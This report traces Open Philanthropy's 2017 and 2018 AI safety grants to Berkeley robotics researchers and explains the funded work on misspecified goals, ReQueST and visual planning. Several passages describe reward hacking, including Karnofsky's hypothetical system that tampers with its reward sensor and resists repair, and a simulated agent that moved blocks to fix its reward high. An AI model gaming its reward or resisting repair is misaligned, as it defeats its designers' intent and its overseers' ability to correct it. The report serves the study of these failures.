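# Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants to Sergey Levine, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel at UC Berkeley

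## Who received the money, how much, and for what

In 2017 and 2018 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, made two awards for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on AI safety, the study of how to stop AI systems from doing serious harm. The first award went to a project under Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, and the second paid for work by Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar. The funder's records show no joint award to Abbeel and Levine, although they have often written papers together.

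Open Philanthropy advised donors on where to give, so it speaks of "recommending" grants. For most of its history it worked mainly with one donor, Good Ventures, the charitable foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### The two awards

Open Philanthropy made the first award in October 2017, as two gifts totaling $1,450,016 for a four-year project. Its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* sets out the terms. Levine and Dragan would each spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. They planned to start by studying how a badly specified goal can make a robot misbehave, but they were free to change focus during the four years. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI, investigated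 the proposal.

Dewey also investigated the second award, which consisted of two grants totaling $1,145,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy recommended them so that Abbeel and Tamar could pay PhD students and summer undergraduates to work on generative models, which learn the patterns in data well enough to produce new examples. The hope was that such models could make AI systems more robust and easier to interpret. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* gives the award date as November 2018.

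Levine works on robots that learn from experience. His earlier results include a neural network that learned to control a robot arm directly from camera images. Dragan studies how robots and people interact, and had worked on theoretical safety problems such as whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Abbeel directed the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab and co-directed the Berkeley AI Research lab, according to a biography in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), and had founded three companies. Tamar is a machine-learning researcher who had already published with Abbeel and Levine.

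*An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, the 2017 proposal, names only Levine and Dragan as principal investigators. A reader could easily think Abbeel shared this grant, because he co-wrote seven of the fifteen works the proposal cites, three with Levine and four with Dragan.

Open Philanthropy had recommended an earlier and larger award to Berkeley in 2016, $5,555,550 over five years, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The list of co-principal investigators and collaborators includes Abbeel and Dragan but not Levine.

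Open Philanthropy's own annual review may have added to the confusion over who received the Berkeley money. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive, reported about $40 million of giving on AI risk in 2017. He attributed $6.5 million of this to three grants for technical safety research and named one recipient only as "Berkeley AI Research", the lab that Abbeel co-directed. The amounts suggest that this was the $1,450,016 grant to Levine and Dragan. The other two grants were $1,337,600 to Percy Liang's lab at Stanford and $3,750,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, as listed in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Together, the three grants total $6,537,616.

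### A robot, a door and a vase

In the 2017 grant, "objective misspecification" means a badly specified goal, and explaining it requires two other terms. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that gives each outcome its number. In a video game, it can be the score.

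Most tasks have no score, so somebody has to write one. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019), which Abbeel and Dragan co-wrote, gives the example of a household robot. Its owner, Alice, tells it to go to the purple door but forgets to add that it should not break a vase along the way.

The reward in their example is a weighted sum of features of the situation. A version with two features is enough to show the problem:

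*reward at each step = a × (1 if the robot is at the door, otherwise 0) + b × (number of broken vases)*

Alice's instruction amounts to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Suppose the robot has ten steps. If it goes straight over the vase, it reaches the door at step four and collects 7 points, one for each step from the fourth to the tenth. If it goes around, it arrives at step six and collects 5, so it should break the vase. But suppose Alice really wanted *b* = −1. If the vase breaks at step two, it stays broken for nine steps, so the direct route earns 7 − 9 = −2 points, while the detour still earns 5.

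Objective misspecification is this mismatch between the reward function as written and what its designer wanted. The robot has not malfunctioned, and more training would only make it better at taking the direct route. Shah and colleagues built a small simulated room in which a robot that followed the specified reward walked over the vase.

The broken vase is a side effect, something the reward function left out. A system can also exploit what the function includes, earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This is called reward hacking. Karnofsky described an extreme case in 2016, in which a capable system might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum, and then avoid letting anyone repair it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues treated side effects and reward hacking as two broad ways designers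 end up with the wrong objective. They expected both to matter more as systems grew more sophisticated and their surroundings more complex. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example, and Levine and Dragan proposed to look for such failures in physical robots.

### Why the funder paid established professors

Open Philanthropy gave three aims for the 2017 grant. It wanted to encourage top researchers to work on AI alignment and safety, and so build a pipeline of younger ones. It wanted progress on technical problems. And it wanted the field as a whole to grow. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue what their operators intend.)

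The reasoning behind the grants dates from spring 2016, when Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for making AI risk a priority. "Transformative AI" meant AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, and Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance of it within twenty years. Karnofsky thought leading machine-learning researchers should lead the work on the risks, but their field gave them little incentive to do so. Open Philanthropy had by then held 25 conversations with researchers, most of whom did not seem to have spent much time on the question. Karnofsky also worried that if a funder promoted lines of research that leading researchers had not accepted, their colleagues might take risk-focused work less seriously.

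Grants to well-known professors were a response to both problems. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk from the year of the Levine and Dragan grant, argued that academic machine learning already had people with the skills that alignment research needs but lacked a working research community. Students need professors to host them, professors need students who care about the problem, and both need workshops where they can meet. A grant to a professor pays for some of the professor's time and much of the time of several students, and such grants were then Open Philanthropy's main way of supporting students.

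An obvious objection was that training a generation of researchers takes a long time, and Open Philanthropy cared most about scenarios in which transformative AI came soon. Dewey replied that PhD students already have many of the necessary skills, so getting them to start on these problems is among the quickest ways to produce experts. Dewey was less sure about the strategy as a whole and said that growing the field might be the wrong approach. Its advantage was that a funder can measure the field's growth, since there is no way to test which grants improved the long-term future.

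In the summer of 2017, Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant to Percy Liang at Stanford that was very similar to the Levine and Dragan grant. It was for $1,337,600 over four years, to cover about 20% of Liang's research time and about three graduate students, and had the same three aims. Open Philanthropy called it one of a number of such grants that it planned. It disagreed with Liang about which problems were most important, but chose to leave the research agenda open and keep discussing it with him.

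The other grant, $2.4 million over four years, went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, where Yoshua Bengio led one of the best-known deep-learning groups. Open Philanthropy (2017) stressed that many of the most talented young researchers passed through Bengio's lab on their way to other jobs. Bengio had freedom in how he spent the money, but Open Philanthropy would probably not renew the grant if half or more of it went to research that Open Philanthropy did not find promising.

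Open Philanthropy's published account of the Levine and Dragan grant is much shorter and has no comparable discussion of doubts or renewal. The first of the three aims, drawing established researchers into AI safety, probably fits Levine better than Dragan, who had already published on the subject and joined Russell's center. The proposal describes Levine's earlier work as robotics, uncertainty estimation and inverse reinforcement learning (working out a reward function from someone's behavior), and uses the phrase "AI safety" only for Dragan's.

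### What the sums come to

Spread evenly, the 2017 grant comes to about $362,500 a year and the 2018 grant, though smaller in total, to about $381,700. Liang's grant comes to $334,400 a year. These are ordinary amounts for a professor and a few students, and small compared with the $30 million that Open Philanthropy recommended to OpenAI in 2017.

It is not publicly known how much of the money Berkeley spent on students, the professors' own time or robots. No public budget breakdown has turned up for either award, and the 2017 proposal contains no budget. Open Philanthropy also does not explain why each award came in two parts.

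In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory, which works on AI agents that operate with and around people. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* also mentions a related grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, without giving the amount. It does not describe the $775,000 as a renewal of the 2017 project, whose four years would have ended around the end of 2021.

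### How to tie a paper to a grant

The best evidence that a grant helped pay for a paper is a line in the paper, usually in the acknowledgements, that names Open Philanthropy as a funder. This report calls such a paper an "acknowledged paper". This evidence is imperfect because a Berkeley paper can name Open Philanthropy for several reasons.

| Award | Date | Amount | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
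| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Russell, with Abbeel, Dragan and others |
| The 2017 grant | October 2017 | $1,450,016 over four years | Levine and Dragan |
| PhD fellowships, first class | May 2018 | about $1,245,000 over five years | seven individual researchers |
| The 2018 grant | November 2018 | $1,145,000 over three years | Abbeel and Tamar |
| InterACT Laboratory | February 2025 | $775,000 | Dragan |

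In the February 2019 paper about the vase, Shah and colleagues thank "the Open Philanthropy Project" for support without saying which award they mean. The center grant, the 2017 grant and the 2018 grant were all running at the time. The paper's subject is close to that of the 2017 grant, and Dragan is an author. But they also thank the researchers at Russell's center and published their code under the center's name, so the center grant is the most likely source.

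*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a reinforcement learning paper Levine co-wrote, mentions Open Philanthropy in its acknowledgements only because one of his co-authors held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. The paper credits the National Science Foundation, two military research programs and computing resources from Google for supporting the research itself. The fellowships were a separate scheme, for which Open Philanthropy chose its first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. The acknowledgement is therefore no evidence that the 2017 grant paid for anything in the paper.

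A paper without such a line is even harder to link to a grant. Grant money may have paid a student's salary without the authors mentioning it. But Levine, Dragan and Abbeel all had other funders and published a great deal, so a matching author, date and subject can make a link to one of the grants plausible but can't confirm it.

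## The Levine and Dragan project: robots with badly specified goals

The 2017 proposal notes that most work on flexible AI systems relies on optimization, a search for behavior that scores well on a written objective. A more powerful search makes the system more capable, but also better at finding high-scoring behavior that nobody wanted. Levine and Dragan wanted to see how this problem was first showing up in the robots of the day, and how much existing remedies could help.

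### Why they wanted real robots

Their main argument was that as a robot's surroundings become more complex, the number of ways to misread or abuse a simple hand-written reward plausibly grows exponentially. They gave no derivation, but a simple count shows the idea. Suppose Alice's reward covers only reaching the purple door, and every other object in the room can end up intact or broken. With three objects, there are 2³ = 8 possible outcomes in which the robot reaches the door. All of them earn the same reward, but Alice is happy with only one. With twenty objects, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such outcomes, and Alice is still happy with only one.

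The count exaggerates the danger, because a robot has no reason to break things that are not in its way. But Levine and Dragan mainly used the argument to justify their method. If the failures depend on how complex the environment is, an experiment in a simple environment will miss many of them. They therefore proposed to study physical robots that go on learning from experience in the real world, which they called lifelong learning. They had four questions:

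1. How far can current and near-future algorithms abuse or misread simple instructions under these conditions?
2. What problems appear that the AI safety literature has not identified?
3. How well do existing remedies work, and what new ones would let people oversee such robots?
4. Are the failures obvious or hidden, and do any simple signs give them away?

### The planned experiments

The candidates included robot arms that would set a table or do basic cleaning, and mobile robots that would deliver objects or map an outdoor area. In preliminary work, robots had already learned to push objects and avoid obstacles in the laboratory. Levine and Dragan expected to build much more complex skills within the first year.

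In some experiments, Levine and Dragan would deliberately give a robot a goal that was likely to be wrong. For example, a robot might be asked to grasp a fragile object. If the reward depends only on whether the object is in the gripper, the robot loses nothing by crushing it. In another example, a mobile robot asked to deliver a container of liquid could engage in reward hacking by emptying the container first, which makes the job easier but the delivery useless. Suppose the robot earns 10 points when the container arrives and loses 1 point per minute. Carrying the full container carefully takes six minutes and earns 4 points. Pouring out the liquid takes one minute and driving fast takes three, so the robot earns 6 points.

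After small pilots, the project would run larger, open-ended studies in which robots operate continuously in the real world, possibly among people. It would also look at how robots respond when people intervene in their work.

Levine and Dragan also wanted to study failures that come from a robot's experience. In an earlier experiment by Levine and colleagues, a robot learned to grasp by trying many objects. It found a good way to pick up rubber erasers early on, and then overwhelmingly chose erasers. A robot that decides what to try also decides what data it learns from, so an early success can bias the data it collects later. The proposal treats this as separate from a badly specified goal, but the two are hard to separate here because, if every successful grasp earns the same reward, picking the easiest object is a good way to earn it.

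The proposal lists three kinds of remedy. The first is to have the robot estimate its own uncertainty so that it can be careful in unfamiliar situations. The second is to learn the reward from people, for example by watching what they do, instead of writing it by hand. The third is to use decision-making methods that people can inspect and control more easily, such as planning with an explicit model of the world. Levine and Dragan promised to test all three on physical robots, and the second and third with real users.

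### ReQueST: asking about things that have not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) combined elements of all three remedies in a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Siddharth Reddy, a Berkeley researcher, did the work during an internship at the AI company DeepMind. Levine was also a co-author, as were Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind.

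A common way to learn a reward from a person is to let the system act and then ask the person to rate what it did. The person can rate only what the system happened to do, so the system has to enter a dangerous situation before it can learn that the situation is dangerous. ReQueST avoids this by having the person rate imaginary behavior.

The system first learns a model of its environment from recorded experience, to predict what each action leads to. It then uses the model to generate sequences of behavior, called trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels. The system generates new trajectories based on what the networks have learned, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The system acts in the environment itself only after this, planning ahead to find the actions with the highest predicted reward.

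The predicted reward for a step is a weighted sum:

*predicted reward = p(good) × R(good) + p(unsafe) × R(unsafe) + p(neutral) × R(neutral)*

Each *p* is the average of the four networks' probabilities, and each *R* is a constant that the researchers choose. In their navigation test, the constants were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Suppose a step's average probabilities are 70% good, 10% unsafe and 20% neutral. Its predicted reward is 0.7 − 1 + 0 = −0.3, so the agent has reason to avoid the step even though it is probably good. In a car-racing test, the constants were 10, −1 and 0, because the researchers did not want the car to drive too cautiously. The same probabilities would give a reward of 7 − 0.1 + 0 = 6.9. People therefore still write part of the reward by hand, and that part determines how much risk the agent takes.

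To choose what to ask, the system looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

*J(τ) + λ log p(τ)*

Here *J*(τ) is a score for how useful the user's answer would be, *p*(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under the model of the environment, and λ sets the balance between the two. An ordinary trajectory might have *J* = 1 and *p* = 0.1, and a strange one *J* = 4 and *p* = 0.001. If λ is 0, only usefulness counts, so the strange one scores higher, at 4 against 1. If λ is 1, the ordinary one scores higher, at 1 − 2.3 = −1.3 against 4 − 6.9 = −2.9. With a low λ, the questions are informative but may make no sense to the user. Raising λ makes them more realistic, but the system may learn little from the answers.

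ReQueST uses four versions of *J*, each of which produces a different type of question. The first favors trajectories on which the four networks' predictions differ, since a label there is likely to change those predictions. The second favors trajectories with the highest predicted reward. This checks for reward hacking, because if the predicted reward is high and the user disagrees, the user's label reveals the error before the system has acted on it. The third favors trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which gives the networks more examples of danger. The fourth favors trajectories unlike any the user has already labeled.

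### What the navigation test showed

The main safety test took place in a two-dimensional square containing a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right corner, close to the trap, and had to go around it.

The researchers compared ReQueST with two simpler methods limited to questions about places the agent had visited. One sent the agent wherever the current predictions were highest, and the other moved it at random. Both rarely reached the trap during training, so they never learned about it, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

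The test also included a case of reward hacking. The first examples showed the agent moving up and to the right to reach the goal, and the networks wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction would be better. ReQueST's high-reward questions were therefore about the far corner, beyond the goal. The user labeled them neutral, which corrected the mistake.

These results come from very favorable conditions. The "user" was a program that always gave the correct label. The researchers had written the model of the environment by hand, and they set λ to 0, so a question could be about any point in the square, even one the agent couldn't reach. They described this part of the setup as a sanity check in which they expected λ = 0 to work best. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. And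 when Reddy and colleagues removed the high-reward questions but kept the other three types, the agent did no worse in the square. The test therefore shows that the high-reward questions can expose reward hacking, but not that they were necessary.

ReQueST also beat the simpler methods in the car-racing game, where it had to learn its model of the environment from images. But it learned that model from random driving, which can be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues suggested using recordings of safe human behavior instead.

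### A later test with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried this suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Legg and Leike were again among the authors, but Levine and Dragan were not. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena seen from the agent's point of view. Twenty paid contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger, and the system learned its model of the environment from their recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours rating imagined trajectories by drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

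In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning method, and the contractors' mistakes caused all the falls that occurred with ReQueST. The ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. But even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge.

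A second version tested for tampering. The agent received its reward through the distance between two blocks in the arena, so it could change the reward by moving them. The standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high value, and collected hardly any apples. This is a small-scale example of the sensor tampering Karnofsky had described in 2016. Only the agents trained with ReQueST could do the task.

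Rahtz and colleagues specified a goal badly themselves. They had told the contractors to give higher ratings the closer the agent was to an apple. An agent that maximized those ratings would walk up to an apple and stay there rather than eat it, because an eaten apple disappears. They fixed this by adding a hand-written bonus for eating.

They also named conditions that real tasks may not meet. ReQueST needs people to recognize danger, and future systems might tamper in ways that people cannot recognize. It also works best when warning signs appear just before an accident, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They left physical robots to future work.

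### Which papers credit Open Philanthropy

ReQueST fits the proposal's questions, both project leaders are authors, and it appeared during the grant period. But the only financial support listed in its acknowledgements is a fellowship from the chipmaker NVIDIA, so it is not among the papers that credit the grant. Rahtz and colleagues name no funder.

Two other papers from the period do credit Open Philanthropy, and Dragan is an author of both, without Levine. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked on the second remedy, learning rewards from people. They treated many kinds of human behavior as a choice among options, in which a person is more likely to pick an option with a higher reward:

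*probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × its reward)*

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose a robot shows Alice the two routes to the purple door and she picks the detour. If the vase does not matter to her, the direct route is worth 7 points and the detour 5. If it does, the direct route is worth −2 and the detour is still worth 5. With β = 1, Alice would pick the detour 12% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second. A robot that began with even odds should now put the probability that the vase matters at 89%. With β = 0.2, it should put that probability at only 67%.

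The formula also applies to choices that people do not intend as messages. If someone has lined up shoes by the door, a robot can infer that the person wants the shoes left that way. Jeon and colleagues warned that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

The other acknowledged paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), is about teamwork in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Agents trained only with copies of themselves played very well together but badly with people. In one kitchen, such an agent used only one of the two pots and waited for its human partner to serve soup from it while the partner filled the other. In a study with 60 people, agents trained with a simple model of human play did better in three of five kitchens and about as well in the other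 two. The agents had the correct goal, and the problem came from their narrow experience, as it did with the erasers.

Neither paper identifies the award. The money could also have come from the center grant, which supported Dragan's work too, or from the student fellowships. The coordination paper's acknowledgments include researchers at both Russell's center and Dragan's laboratory, while the only group Jeon and colleagues thank is Dragan's laboratory. This makes the 2017 grant a slightly more likely source for their paper, but the evidence is weak.

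Several other papers are close to the proposal in subject but do not credit Open Philanthropy. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, deals with people who misunderstand the machine they are controlling, whose actions can mislead a system trying to infer their goals. *SQIL* (2019), by the same three researchers, presents a way to imitate a person without writing or learning a detailed reward: the system earns 1 point for each step in the person's demonstrations and 0 for each of its own. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which Levine co-wrote, shows that simulated robots trained to be robust could still have hidden failures, losing to opponents that confused them with strange movements. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) came partly from Dragan's laboratory.

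| Paper | Project leaders among the authors | Funders in the acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Do You Think You're Going?* | Levine and Dragan | Berkeley, Berkeley DeepDrive, Amazon, National Science Foundation, US Air Force |
| *SQIL* | Levine and Dragan | Intel, Berkeley DeepDrive, NVIDIA, National Science Foundation, US Air Force |
| ReQueST | Levine and Dragan | NVIDIA |
| *Adversarial Policies* | Levine | None |
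| *On the Utility of Learning about Humans* | Dragan | Open Philanthropy, National Science Foundation |
| Jeon and colleagues | Dragan | Open Philanthropy, US Navy, National Science Foundation |
| *Value Alignment Verification* | Dragan | US Air Force, US Navy and National Science Foundation (for Dragan's laboratory) |

All three papers that Levine and Dragan wrote together credit only other funders. In the doctoral thesis *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), one of Levine's students thanks Open Philanthropy for its support and then thanks the managers of its fellowship program, so this support too may have come from a fellowship rather than the grant. The three joint papers are only a few of those that Levine and Dragan published between 2018 and 2022, and others may credit the grant.

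None of these papers reports the long-running study of reward hacking in physical robots that Levine and Dragan promised in their proposal. By their own argument, this is a serious gap, because a square with one trap is too simple to reveal most of the failures they were worried about. But Open Philanthropy had left them free to change focus, so the grant would have allowed a move from robots to simulations.

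## The Abbeel and Tamar project: plans that people can inspect

Good Ventures recorded the purpose of the 2018 grant as "interpretable decision making with generative models". The work by Abbeel and Tamar that fits this best is visual planning, in which a robot first produces a series of images leading from the present scene to the goal, then moves. Tamar explained in *Visual Plan Imagination*, a talk at a workshop on safety in decision-making, that a person can look at the images before the robot acts and step in if something is wrong.

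Most learned controllers don't produce a plan that a person can inspect. Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses directly into an action. For a robot that handles rope, an action can be four numbers that specify where to grab the rope and where to drop it. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the rope will end up on the wrong side of an obstacle, so the only way to check such a policy is to run it. Visual planning shows people imagined behavior so that they can check a particular plan. The ReQueST method of Reddy and colleagues also showed people imagined behavior, but used it to learn a reward.

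### From imagined rope to real rope

The first step came in July 2018, four months before the grant, in a paper by Kurutach, Tamar and colleagues (2018), including Abbeel and Russell. *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* builds on a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The model generates pairs of images showing a scene before and after a small change, and ties each image to a short list of numbers called an abstract state. To plan, the system finds the abstract states of the current and goal images, works out a route between them, and turns the points along the route back into images.

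One test used a simple map of two rooms separated by a solid wall. Points on opposite sides of the wall are close together, but no path connects them. Causal InfoGAN gave a correct answer 98% of the time, including when the right answer was that no route existed. Three methods that grouped points by distance were correct 7% to 12% of the time. Kurutach and colleagues also generated plausible sequences of a rope changing shape, but no robot carried them out.

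*Learning Robotic Manipulation through Visual Planning and Acting* (Wang, Kurutach and colleagues, 2019) added a PR2 research robot, which had to move a rope with one end fixed around obstacles. Causal InfoGAN generated the images in the plan. A second network, the inverse model, took the current camera image and the next image in the plan and output an action to get from one to the other. The training data came from 2,000 random pokes by the robot and 10,000 further images that the researchers collected by moving the rope themselves.

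The hardest test put the obstacles in new positions. About 15% of the plans looked physically possible, and the robot successfully carried out 20% of those. Wang and colleagues argued that people can catch most failures by looking at the plan. On these figures, a person inspecting 100 plans would catch about 85 of the 97 failures. The other 12 would pass inspection but fail because the inverse model could not carry them out. The researchers called the results a proof of concept and thought more data would improve them.

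### Finding a path through generated images

*Hallucinative Topological Memory for Zero-Shot Visual Planning* (Liu, Kurutach and colleagues, 2020) is the most developed version of the idea. It builds on a 2018 method that stores images from past exploration and links those that can follow one another, so a plan is a path through stored images. That method's drawback is that if somebody moves an obstacle, the stored images no longer match the scene, and the robot has to explore again.

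Liu and colleagues replaced the stored images with generated ones. Their method has four steps:

1. A generative model receives a picture of the new scene, such as the position of a wall, and produces many images of where the movable object could be.
2. A second network scores every pair of images by how plausibly one can follow the other.
3. A standard search algorithm finds the shortest path from the present image to the goal image, counting implausible steps as long.
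4. A local controller, again an inverse model, tries to reach each image on the path in turn. The system makes a new plan at regular intervals.

The score *f* comes from a guessing task. During training, the network sees one image together with several candidates, only one of which really came soon afterwards. It learns to make the following quantity small:

*loss = −log( f(true next image) ÷ sum of f over all candidates )*

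Suppose the true image scores 8 and three others score 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The true image's share of the total is 80%, and the loss is 0.22. If the true image scores 2 and the others score 4, 2 and 2, its share is only 20% and the loss rises to 1.61. Training therefore raises the scores of steps that really happen.

In the simpler of the two versions that Liu and colleagues proposed, the length of a step is 1/*f*. In an example with three images of a block and a wall, the block is to the left of the wall in image A, level with the wall's open end in B, and to the right of the wall, at the goal, in C.

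| Step | Score *f* | Length 1/*f* |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 0.25 |
| B to C | 5 | 0.20 |
| A to C, through the wall | 0.2 | 5.00 |

The route through B has a length of 0.45, against 5 for the direct step, so the search sends the block around the wall. The original memory method instead linked two images whenever their score passed a cutoff, and it counted all links equally. If its network wrongly scored the step from A to C above the cutoff, the direct route would have one link and the detour two, so the plan would go through the wall. With lengths of 1/*f*, a small error does less harm, because the score for the direct step would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 2.2 before the search chose it.

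A drawback is that the search always finds some path, even when the task is impossible, because every image has a link to every other. A person looking at the plan would have to notice that one of its steps could not happen.

### Success rates and a panel of five

Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, partly because other researchers can repeat simulated tests more easily than tests on a particular robot. In the first task, a block had to get around a straight wall. In the second, the obstacle had three jointed parts and could change shape. They ran 20 trials of each task, using obstacle arrangements the system had not seen in training.

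| Method | Straight wall | Jointed obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinative Topological Memory | 95% | 100% |
| Earlier memory method, with generated images | 55% | 30% |
| Visual Foresight, comparing whole images | 25% | 0% |
| Visual Foresight, told to track the green block | 90% | 35% |
| Inverse model without a plan | 20% | 25% |

The comparison with the earlier memory method is fair because both methods used the same generated images and the same controller, and Liu and colleagues replaced the earlier method's cutoff with a smoother rule that worked slightly better. The gap therefore comes from the new way of scoring steps. Visual Foresight, which Levine co-developed, predicts video of the result of each possible action. With extra information about the block, it succeeded in 18 of the 20 trials on the easier task, one fewer than the new method. It fell far behind on the harder task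 because it could not predict far enough ahead.

In a third task, the system had to turn a block of unfamiliar shape and fit it through an opening. It succeeded in 7 of 10 hard trials, compared with 3 for the inverse model alone and 1 for Visual Foresight. In a simulation where a robot arm had to carry a block around a wall, the method produced workable plans for 12 of 14 tasks.

To test interpretability, Liu and colleagues asked five people to score five plans from each method in each task. The raters judged whether the images looked like the training data, whether a single action could accomplish each step, and whether the plan reached the goal. On the second question, where 1 means yes, the new method averaged 0.88 for the straight wall and 0.96 for the jointed obstacle. The earlier memory method averaged zero for both obstacles because its plans showed the block jumping across the wall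 or splitting in two.

Five people are too few for precise comparisons, and the questions cover only part of what a safety check needs. The panel judged whether plans looked realistic, but did not have to spot a dangerous plan among harmless ones, as a person supervising a robot would.

The results also give a reason to doubt that a robot will do what its plan shows. The earlier memory method brought the block to the goal in 11 of 20 trials with the straight wall, although the panel found its plans physically impossible, so the block must often have taken a route that the images did not show. Those plans were bad, but the same controller follows the good ones. Liu and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the block ended up close enough to the goal, whatever route it took. Regular replanning makes the problem worse, because a person who approved the first plan has not seen the later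 ones. Some dangers are also hard to see in a picture, such as how tightly a gripper is squeezing a fragile object.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

The quality of a generated plan depends on the model that produces it, and such models can fail in scenes unlike their training data. In the same workshop talk, Tamar called novelty detection, the task of recognizing unfamiliar inputs, an important component of visual planning. Two of the acknowledged papers are about novelty detection.

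Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, used variational autoencoders. These have an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. In one of their two methods, training pulls the codes of normal examples toward one region and the codes of a few known anomalies toward another. The score of a new input is then

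*score = −(error in rebuilding the input) − (distance of its code from the normal region)*

and the system flags inputs with low scores. If a familiar image has an error of 20 and a distance of 5, it scores −25. A strange one with an error of 30 and a distance of 25 scores −55, so a cutoff of −40 separates them.

Training on a few known anomalies helped a great deal. In a test on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one class counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies. A system trained only on normal images ranked a normal image above an anomaly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When anomalies from just one of the nine classes made up 1% of the training data, the figure rose to about 75%, even though the test included all nine. Daniel and colleagues also applied the method to planning a robot's movements. When they gave the model points on the edges of obstacles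 as anomalies, it generated far fewer positions in which the robot would hit something.

*Soft-IntroVAE* (Daniel and Tamar, 2020) addressed a failure in an earlier kind of image model, the variational autoencoder. Earlier researchers had trained one on photographs of animals and vehicles, and it rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs themselves, so a robot relying on it to flag unfamiliar images would get no warning. Daniel and Tamar trained the encoder to give real images high ratings and generated images low ones, while the decoder learned to produce images that the encoder would rate highly. The resulting model rated the photographs well above the house numbers. But most of the paper is about generating better images, with new faces among its main examples.

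The acknowledgments in both papers list the Israel Science Foundation and the Open Philanthropy Project Fund. Neither mentions the Berkeley award, and Tamar had by then moved to the Technion in Israel. The 2018 grant is still the likely source of the Open Philanthropy funding, because it is the only one of the funder's Berkeley awards that names Tamar, and the papers' subject matches its aim of making AI systems more robust.

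The link between the grant and the visual planning papers is weaker. None of the three preprints names a funder, though the conference versions may. The first preprint came out before the grant, so the grant cannot have paid for that work. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), an earlier paper by Abbeel, Tamar and others on classifying images with generative models, credits Siemens and the US Navy, so the two researchers had started on the subject with other funding.

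| Paper | Project leaders among the authors | Funders named |
|---|---|---|
| *Safer Classification by Synthesis* | Abbeel and Tamar | Siemens, US Navy |
| Kurutach and colleagues (preprint) | Abbeel and Tamar | None |
| Wang and colleagues (preprint) | Abbeel and Tamar | None |
| Liu and colleagues (preprint) | Abbeel and Tamar | None |
| *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* | Tamar | Israel Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy |
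| *Soft-IntroVAE* | Tamar | Israel Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy |
| Decision Transformer | Abbeel | Berkeley Deep Drive, Open Philanthropy, National Science Foundation |

### Decision Transformer

The last paper in the table, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), has little to do with inspecting plans. It applied the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to reinforcement learning. Abbeel was one of nine authors, who came from Berkeley, Facebook and Google.

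Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action in a record of past behavior, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. At each moment, the record contains the total reward still to come, the situation, and the action taken. After training, the user states the total reward they want, and the network produces the actions that would usually go with it. Each time the system earns some reward, the program subtracts it from that total.

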